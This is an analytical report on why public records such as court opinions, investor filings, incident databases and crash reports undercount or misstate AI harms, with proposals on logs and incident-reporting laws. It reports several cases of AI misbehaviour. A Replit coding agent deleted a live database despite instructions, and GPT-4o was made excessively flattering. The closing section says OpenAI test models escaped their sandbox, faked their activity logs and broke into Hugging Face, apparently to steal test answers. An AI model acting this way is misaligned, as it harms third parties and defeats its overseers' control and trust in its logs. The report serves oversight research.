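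Other suits fail before a judge considers the harm. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. An appeals court held that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, barred the claims, and it did not decide whether the algorithm had caused any harm.

A suit that settles early may produce no opinion. The search also excluded state court cases, such as *Raine v. OpenAI* and *New Mexico v. Meta*, and would miss a federal opinion about an "algorithm" that never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence". GovInfo is also incomplete. Martin writes in *District Court Opinions that Remain Hidden Despite a Longstanding Congressional Mandate* that many thousands of federal trial court decisions remain hard for the public to reach.

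In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) found that the number of federal trial court cases and motions a researcher can see varies vastly with the data source, enough to affect estimates of how often litigants win. They recommend working from docket sheets, which would also include AI cases that settled without an opinion. This would take far more work than searching GovInfo because someone would have to identify the AI cases from the filings.

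### What companies told investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their main risks in annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. False or incomplete statements in these reports can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025).

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether these reports had covered the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused. They started with 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. Only 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from both before and after the incident.

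Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or lack of robustness, and labeled passages in the companies' risk sections the same way. The researchers counted an incident as missed if the company had not already disclosed that risk type when the incident began, and then neither disclosed it in its next regular filing nor reported the incident itself.

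For example, in December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports before or after, so the incident counted as a miss. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had listed "harmful content" among its AI risks, and those two words were enough for the incident to count as covered.

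Even by this generous standard, companies missed 950 of the 1,901 incidents (50.0%), disclosing the risk type neither before nor after. They disclosed it both before and after the incident in 845 cases (44.5%), only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in 7. They missed 33% of system failures but 98% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%).

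The 50% share of missed incidents depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any mention of any AI harm is enough. The 98% changes more, dropping to 58% with the broad categories. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the finer division because, under a broad one, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the whole information environment. This seems right. Companies missed social system harms more often than system failures under all three methods.

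The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most companies probably added warnings about AI because it was getting so much public attention, rather than because they had learned from their own failures. The study found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company.

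In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test to 307 incidents at 21 listed companies, checking whether the company disclosed the incident itself within 12 months. Companies did so for four incidents (1.3%), and for three more they disclosed a directly related legal consequence. The disclosed incidents tended to involve formal legal action or large sums, such as about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise. Companies used general language about AI risks for 278 of the 307 incidents, but it often had little to do with the incident.

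The two studies treat such general language differently, but both find that companies almost never tell investors about specific incidents. The studies are not fully independent, because both use the AI Incident Database and the same large companies dominate both samples. Neither provides much evidence about private developers such as OpenAI, which has no SEC filings to check but was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

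A company that leaves an incident out of its filings has not necessarily broken the law. The SEC requires companies to disclose material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Materiality depends on the company as a whole, so an accident that puts 24 people in hospital may not be material to a business of Amazon's size. Some database entries are also unproven allegations. And a 2024 Supreme Court ruling prevents investors from suing over pure silence under the main rule against misleading statements, although the SEC can still act.

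Covered incidents can raise legal problems too. A company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, and the SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook and others over data misuse and breaches. The labels "missed" and "covered" are therefore little evidence of who complied with the law. They are better evidence of the filings' purpose, which is to inform investors, so a harm that costs the company nothing has no obvious place in the filings.

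### How the route to disclosure shapes the numbers

Some failures become public because they hurt someone, and others because a researcher looked for them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference matters for AI agents, which act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The researchers gathered 602 candidate reports from 2022 to 2026 and merged duplicates to get 487 records, each of which needed a source and a supporting quotation.

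The registry also records whether anyone suffered real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

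| How the event became public | Records | Real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall share of records with real harm, 38%, is nearly meaningless as a measure of danger because it depends on what gets published. If researchers had published none of their vulnerabilities and demonstrations, the registry would have 202 records and the share would be 89%, even with no change in how agents behaved. Individual publishers also affect the share. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. This rises to 31% without the records from one prolific research site, and to 40% without those from the ten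 largest sources.

The same problem makes it hard to tell from those 336 records whether autonomy makes agents more harmful. The share of records with real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed a person's approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, accounted for 76 of the 83 records on assistants and 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents.

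When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes, using all 487 records, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the steep rise disappeared. The adjustment could hide a real effect, so this doesn't show that autonomy is safe. If autonomous agents do cause more harm, more of their records will come from failures in actual use, and giving every level the same mix removes that difference. The group that needed approval also had too few failures in actual use for a reliable adjustment.

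The labels also deserve some caution, because one curator assigned or settled them and the second reviewer could see them while checking. The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent tests agents with 1,054 cases, all of them attacks through instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database on its own. Knowing that such failures happen is enough to reveal this gap.

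### Harms that rarely become an incident

All these counts begin with an event that someone could report, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a problem for harms to children. The study coded 1,331 incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, and gave each at most one code for harm to an individual. Sexualization accounted for 316 incidents and sexual exploitation for 131, together a third of the total, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79.

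These numbers don't show that sexualized images are four times as common as compulsive use. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The case had identifiable victims, images others could see and an obvious wrong to report. All of these may be missing when a child gradually comes to depend on a chatbot. Jiao and colleagues write that dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term trouble with regulating emotions "rarely produce a discrete reportable event".

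Cases of dependency that become public often do so because something worse has happened. In one incident, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life, based on the reported outcome, so the case is not counted under dependency. They recorded the main cause as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design. That cause appears in 146 incidents, so the dataset contains more evidence of unhealthy attachment than the harm codes suggest.

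Some harms on the researchers' list had no incidents, including desensitization and "anxiety / distress". The lack of desensitization incidents fits the argument about slow harms. The zero for anxiety is less informative, because the 36 incidents coded as "emotional distress" probably include similar cases. Before the two coders resolved their disagreements, their agreement scored 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for causes, below the 0.80 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions.

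The study can't measure how many slowly developing harms it missed, because all its evidence comes from incidents that somebody reported. It also includes no child's own account, and no rule requires anyone to report AI incidents specifically because they involve children. Surveys that follow children over several years would be better at detecting dependency.

### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most clearly that public records can miss harms that are spread across many people or build up slowly. Disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence made up 8.5% of the incidents that Yu and colleagues examined but had no clear counterpart in court opinions. In the filings study, companies missed 62 of 64 such incidents. Dependency among children is hard to find even in the incident databases. These harms often involve no single event that would lead someone to sue, warn investors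 or call a reporter.

The studies' findings agree less on system failures, which have no court category of their own but are among the risks that companies disclose most often. One kind of record may therefore cover what another misses, so it is useful to compare them. The comparison is limited, however, because all four studies draw at least partly on existing incident databases, which have the same gaps as press coverage.

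None of the four studies presents its counts as a measure of how often AI systems fail, because a failure must pass through several filters before anyone can count it.

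## What the records can and cannot show about how often systems fail

A harm has to pass six filters before it appears in a public incident database, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). The table shows how many of 1,000 harms would remain after each filter, using invented pass rates because nobody has measured the real ones.

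| Filter | What has to happen | Invented pass rate | Harms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm takes a form that somebody can notice | 0.6 | 600 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognizes it as a failure of AI | 0.3 | 180 |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | 0.5 | 90 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.2 | 18 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 9 |
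| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | 0.9 | 8 |

Real harms go missing from the records in the same way. Most of the defendants the Washington Post reached did not know that police had used face recognition, so they could not attribute their arrests to it. Canadian immigration officials deleted their Chinook spreadsheets every day.

Because the pass rates multiply, a change in one changes the final count in proportion. Suppose a well-publicized lawsuit makes people ask more often whether software was involved, and the attribution rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The database would then gain 16 entries instead of 8 from the same 1,000 harms.

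Differences in how often each kind of harm passes a filter also multiply. If one kind passes each filter 90% of the time and another passes 30% of the time, 531 in 1,000 cases of the first kind reach the database, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the second. Mengesha and colleagues expect a high chance of inclusion for a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on American social media, and a low chance for a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. A database with many chatbot stories and few about credit scores is therefore poor evidence about which does more harm.

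Mengesha and colleagues put more trust in trends, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. If all six pass rates hold steady, twice as many entries mean twice as many harms. But that is a strong assumption for databases that depend on press interest in AI and on where their editors search.

### More harm or more use

Even a complete count of harms can rise simply because more people use a system. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately. In their main example, they ask how often a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it in conversations where Americans seek its support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

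The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. To estimate the real numbers, the researchers combined survey and web traffic data with figures published by OpenAI. The company had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models responded badly in tests.

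| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while their share of all conversations fell by almost half. The database alone would have shown only a steep rise.

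The direction of these estimates is more believable than their size. The researchers applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the rates of bad responses came from tests on "challenging" conversations, so ordinary conversations probably went better. When the researchers allowed for rough errors in their inputs, they estimated a 59% chance that use had risen while the harmful share fell and a 10% chance that both had risen, with the remaining 32% too close to call. The calculation also depends on OpenAI's account of its own product, since nobody else had the data.

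### What the 90% in *Lokken* means

Incomplete data can sometimes set limits on an error rate without giving the rate itself. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* allege that UnitedHealth knows its nH Predict program has a "90% error rate", and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial.

Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that over 90% of denials are reversed, either within the company or by a federal administrative judge. The legal phrase means that they believe this but do not claim to know it firsthand. The figure can only refer to denials that patients appealed, because hardly any denials could be reversed if 99.8% of patients never appealed.

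Suppose that a successful appeal always means the denial was wrong, and a failed one always means it was right. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Then:

*a* × *r* ≤ share of all denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

The complaint's figures imply 200 appeals and 180 reversals for every 100,000 denials. Nobody appealed the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

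The 0.2% is also the wrong figure for these patients. The complaint takes it from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, an analysis of insurance sold through HealthCare.gov by the health policy research organization KFF. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to traditional Medicare, and people with those plans appeal far more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives figures for all services that need advance approval. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024.

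| Source of the figures | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| KFF, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |

Better data raise the lower limit a great deal but barely move the upper one, because most patients still do not appeal.

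UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the 90% claim and says it appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. The inspector general's report weakens that reply. It found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing facility denials by naviHealth, UnitedHealth's subsidiary. For UnitedHealth's own plans the figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The plaintiffs may therefore have been about right on appeals over admission, but several of them lost coverage partway through a stay, and the report did not examine denials of that kind.

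Even a correct figure for appeals would not be nH Predict's error rate. Patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, and an error rate should also count the requests that the insurer approved. The 19 insurers denied 12% of nursing facility requests, so wrong denials made up at least about 2% of all decisions and at most about 12%, even if almost every denial was wrong.

Insurers may reverse a denial for reasons other than having made a mistake. KFF points out that a doctor may have left a document out of the original request. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer may prefer to give in before a case goes to an independent reviewer, whose disagreement could lower the plan's quality rating. The plaintiffs similarly allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when an appeal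 reaches an administrative judge, so that nobody gets far enough to challenge the whole system in court. If this is true, those reversals are weak evidence that the original denials were wrong.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care. To measure its accuracy, someone would have to compare its estimates with how long patients actually needed care.

### A random sample of denials

An earlier study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), avoided the problem of who appeals by drawing a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

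A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The investigators used a more complicated design, so their margin differs somewhat.

Between 2014 and 2016, insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients or providers appealed. In 2018, they denied 1.5 million requests for advance approval and reversed 86,193 of those denials, or 5.7%, after an appeal. The 13% is above the 5.7% minimum and far below the 75%, as one would expect if people mostly appeal when they have a good case. This is only a rough check because the years do not match exactly.

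The 13% figure covers many services and insurers, so it is not an estimate for nH Predict. Applying the same method to a few hundred nH Predict cases would give better evidence of wrong denials than thousands of appeals would.

### Michigan's review of MiDAS

A review of past decisions can show how often a system was wrong, as it did for Michigan's MiDAS program. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 unemployment claims as fraudulent. The state's unemployment agency and the US Department of Labor later re-examined 22,427 of them. They found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

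This is an actual error rate for the cases reviewed, because the agency started from the accusations it had made and did not wait for people to complain. The result is also hard to dismiss because an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

The 93% error rate covers only the accusations that were reviewed. The rate for all accusations would be 39% if every unreviewed case was real fraud and 97% if none was. A later batch suggests that 93% is too high for the whole period. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. If that share held for the rest of the later batch, and the batches did not overlap, about 68% of all the accusations in the two batches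 were wrong.

The state auditor had produced a figure of 92% in February 2016. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Like the 90% in *Lokken*, the 92% therefore covers only appealed cases. It was close to the result of the first review but well above the rough total for both batches. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so some could not appeal in time.

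The review measured how often an accusation was wrong. It could not show how much fraud MiDAS missed, and calculating how likely an innocent claimant was to be accused would require the number of people who claimed benefits. It also measured the whole process, not just the program's rules. The Detroit Free Press obtained records under Michigan's freedom of information law that pointed to a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, as a result, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

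### Which disputes go to trial

Another tempting measure is the share of trials that plaintiffs win. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why this is a poor guide to other disputes in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. A trial is expensive, so both sides gain from settling unless the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. Leaving aside the cost of negotiating, they go to trial only if:

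(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × award > both sides' trial costs

If the award would be $1 million and a trial would cost the two sides $300,000 in total, they would go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeded the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points. When the evidence clearly favors one side, both are likely to make similar estimates, and they settle or the plaintiff gives up, which leaves the close cases for trial. If both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate fairly accurately, plaintiffs win about half of those cases, whether most of the original claims were strong or weak.

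Suppose one developer's software was at fault in 80 of 100 disputes and another's in only 20 of 100. If the clear cases settle or are dropped and 10 doubtful ones for each developer go to trial, each might lose five, and their court records would look identical.

In AI cases, a developer that faces many similar claims often has more at stake than the plaintiff, because a defeat may encourage other people to sue. It has good reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and try the ones it expects to win. Tesla had settled at least four other cases before the *Benavides* trial. A developer may therefore win most of its trials because of which cases it settled, and not necessarily because its software is good.

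Priest and Klein also assumed that both sides could predict the outcome about equally well. This is doubtful when the developer holds the logs and the plaintiff has never seen them. Strong claims can stall because the plaintiff cannot get the evidence, or settle before trial once the evidence comes out. Cen and colleagues found that when courts ordered disclosure, clear flaws in the software often led to a settlement.

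Selection begins before anyone sues, because a patient who wins an appeal has less reason to go to court. This could explain why only two of the first five patients described in the *Lokken* complaint won a formal appeal, even if over 90% of appeals succeed. One of the two, Glennette Kell, persuaded an outside reviewer to restore her coverage in September 2023, then lost her next appeal to the same reviewer 13 days later.

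### Estimating unrecorded cases from two lists

Two incomplete lists of the same kind of harm can sometimes indicate how many cases are missing from both. Epidemiologists call this capture-recapture, after a method for counting wild animals. Suppose one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 30 cases appear on both. The first list contains 30 of the 150 cases on the second, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, there must be 1,000:

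estimated total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different cases between them, so about 680 are on neither.

The formula works only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. AI harms often fail this condition, because a dramatic case attracts reporters, lawyers and regulators. If the true total were 2,000, independent lists of these sizes would share about 15 cases. If dramatic cases raised the overlap to 30, the formula would give 1,000, half the true number.

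Harms that can't appear on either list do not affect the estimate. If the 1,000 were all visible accidents and there were another 9,000 cases of slow harm that nobody reports, the formula would still give 1,000.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair of lists for this purpose, since Mengesha and colleagues believe they draw on largely the same sources. A news database and NHTSA's crash reports are not independent either, because a news story can count as notice of a crash and oblige the company to report it. Police and hospital records might work better for injuries, although one emergency call can lead to a record in each.

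The estimate can also be too high. If a researcher recognizes only 20 of the 30 shared cases, it rises to 1,500. Redacted reports make such mistakes more likely. Comparing court opinions with incident databases would also inflate the estimate, because they tend to cover different subjects and would share few cases even if each covered its own subjects well. A third list can help researchers detect some of these problems. Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of harms, and calculating a rate would also require the number of uses.

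### How records can overstate failures

Records can also make AI look worse than it is. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated", so an entry does not establish that the AI caused the event. Similarly, the injury reports on the TruDi surgical system do not establish that its AI caused the injuries.

Duplicates can inflate counts. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

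General stories in the AI Incident Database cause a different problem. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm the database's 12 entries for 2025 described, and the estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. A count of that year's cases from public sources could therefore range from three to more than 100,000, depending on what counts as a case.

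Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum estimate for most kinds of harm, because so many cases go unreported. Their argument seems right for harms in which AI was involved, but it is weaker for harms that AI caused, since some of the allegations may be false.

Complaints are written to present one side. In *Lokken*, the two sides agree that UnitedHealth covered Gene Lokken's care at a nursing facility from July 1 to July 20, 2022 and then stopped. They disagree about whether nH Predict made the decision to stop. The plaintiffs allege that the company refuses to show patients the program's reports, so they probably had little direct evidence of the program's role when they sued. The company's answer is also one-sided, because it denies everything it does not expressly admit. Readers can separate the agreed facts from the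 disputed ones by comparing the two documents, but not by reading a database entry based only on the complaint.

### Comparing the kinds of record

The table lists the main kinds of record and shows whether each can be used to calculate a failure rate. That calculation requires a count of uses and a reliable way to find the failures among them.

| Record | Who writes it | What it proves well | Main bias | Can it give a rate? |
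|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency case file | Police or other agency staff | How one decision went wrong | People usually request it after something has gone wrong | No |
| Agency log or dataset | Agency staff or their software | How often the agency used a system, and on whom | Missing or unreliable outcomes | Yes, if it covers every use and someone checks the outcomes |
| Company crash report | The company, under a legal duty | That a crash happened and the system was engaged shortly before or during it | The company's wording, redactions and changing thresholds | Yes, with mileage and a fair human comparison, as for Waymo's robotaxis |
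| Police crash report | An officer | Who was hurt, and what the scene looked like | Many crashes go unreported, and officers may not know that software was driving | Only with mileage and a reliable way to identify the system |
| Medical device report | Mostly manufacturers | That someone suspects a particular fault | Underreporting, duplicates and unclear causes | No |
| Complaint in a lawsuit | The plaintiff's lawyers | What the plaintiff alleges | One side chooses the facts | No |
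| Discovery material | Mostly the defendant's staff and systems, before the suit | What the company knew, or what the software did | The parties choose what to file, and settlements hide the rest | Rarely, if it includes complete logs or a random sample |
| Court opinion | A judge | How the law applied to the facts before the court | Most disputes end without one | No |
| Incident database | Editors or software, mainly from news stories | That a kind of failure can happen | Press attention, duplicates and unproven causes | No, though it may suggest a minimum number of harms |
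| Annual report to investors | The company | Which risks the company told investors about | Omits harms that are small for the company | No |
| Appeal statistics | Insurers or agencies | How often challenged decisions change | Most people never appeal | Only upper and lower limits |
| Review of past decisions | An agency, auditor or outside expert | How many of the reviewed decisions were wrong | The choice of cases and the reviewer's standard | Yes, for the cases reviewed, and more widely if the sample is random |

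## Oversight that does not depend on the developer's own account

Most kinds of record cannot give a failure rate, often because nobody noted that software was in use or because its logs were gone before anyone asked for them. New rules could fix some of this, though each has weaknesses.

### Making and keeping records

One proposal that would add little work is to ask about automation on the forms that police and hospitals already fill in. The Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria, a voluntary federal guideline for police crash forms, has included such a question since 2017. But an officer often has only the driver's account, and drivers may want to blame the car or hide that they relied on it.

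Suppose a state has 10,000 crashes a year, and driver assistance was engaged in 200 of them. If officers tick the driver-assistance box on the crash form in half of those 200 and wrongly tick it in 1% of the other 9,800, the forms will show 198 such crashes. That total is close to the true 200, but in 98 of the 198 crashes the system was off. The form should therefore have officers record how they know, for example from the driver or from the car's data. If it also includes the vehicle identification number, a regulator can match the crash to the company's own report.

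On the FDA's form for medical device reports, the manufacturer is better placed than a nurse to state the software version and whether an AI feature was on. Those details would have answered part of the question about the TruDi surgical system, but manufacturers would have to report the number of operations separately.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers of AI agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agents used, and give these records to investigators on request. They describe a customer support agent that usually looks up a person's past orders but gives generic advice when the order system limits its requests. Someone reading only the conversation might blame the model, but an investigator with the log could see that the order system had rejected the agent's request.

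Documentation helps with faults caused by a change to the model. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator would need the earlier and later versions to test that explanation, so developers should keep old versions too.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. The EU has postponed both duties to December 2, 2027 for many systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That six-month minimum is too short for most litigation. In four of the five lawsuits described earlier, the plaintiffs or defense took about a year or more to obtain the key record.

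Germany's Road Traffic Act has a better design. It requires cars with highly or fully automated driving to store the time and place of each switch between driver and system. The data can normally be kept for up to six months, or three years if the car was in a crash. Storing data longer only after a crash limits the privacy risk of keeping everyone's data. The rule would not have covered the Autopilot crash in *Benavides*, because it excludes systems that need the driver's constant attention.

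Developers also need to store logs where the AI system cannot change them. Agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in 2026 faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported.

### Publishing reports by default

A company that wants to hide part of a crash report from the public must justify this to NHTSA. Tesla has still hidden almost all its driver assistance crash narratives, and a court largely upheld the secrecy in 2026. Putting the burden of proof on the company achieves little if the agency accepts broad claims. Congress could require crash narratives to be public, except for specific words that the company can show would cause harm if released.

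Confidentiality protections could also expire. A New York bill, *NY S05000* (BillTrack50, 2025), would require companies to re-apply periodically to keep records they have submitted to state agencies exempt from disclosure. Introduced in February 2025, it has not left committee. An earlier version, *Assembly Bill A9975* (New York State Senate, 2024), had the same aim. The bill would not bind NHTSA, but the idea suits software. Competitors gain little from knowing which version a car ran five years ago, while researchers could still use the information to check whether an update had fixed a fault. Re-application would create work for agencies, but a record would lose its protection if the company did not re-apply.

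If narratives were published, companies might make them vaguer because plaintiffs' lawyers would read them. But Waymo already publishes its narratives, and they were detailed enough for the IIHS researchers to judge individual crashes. Publication can also help a company, as when Tesla's robotaxi narratives showed that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes. To depend less on the company's wording, NHTSA could add a field for who or what was driving in the last five seconds before a crash, with remote operators as an option.

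### What the AI incident laws require

The main laws on AI incidents give the public less information than the crash rules do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

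| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | What happens to the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Exempt from public records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | Exempt from public records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
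| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers (roughly, developers) and some deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |

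California and New York both require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The details come from the statutes, as reproduced by CounselStack for California and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) for New York. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the two EU articles go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them.

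Article 73's reporting duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 27, amendments took effect that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, and from 2028 to others, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules include the ones that define a high-risk system, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until they apply.

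Reporters obtained police files through public records requests, but California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from such requests outright. It also exempts employees' reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. CalMatters (2025) reported that the incident reports will instead go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, but the statute permits officials to share them and does not require it. In New York, a report stays exempt even after the office that receives it passes it to another agency.

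The public will have to rely largely on the yearly summaries. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, so a summary that hides their identities may have to leave out almost everything useful. If it mentioned two loss-of-control incidents, readers could not tell whether both involved the same company. New York's office may be able to give the public more information, because it can write rules requiring companies to publish information after an incident, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

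### An attack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, revealed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack with their safety filters switched off. The test machines were supposed to have no route to the internet except a service for fetching software. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

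A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind.

SB 53's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. This part might have applied, because the agents had faked logs and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgment.

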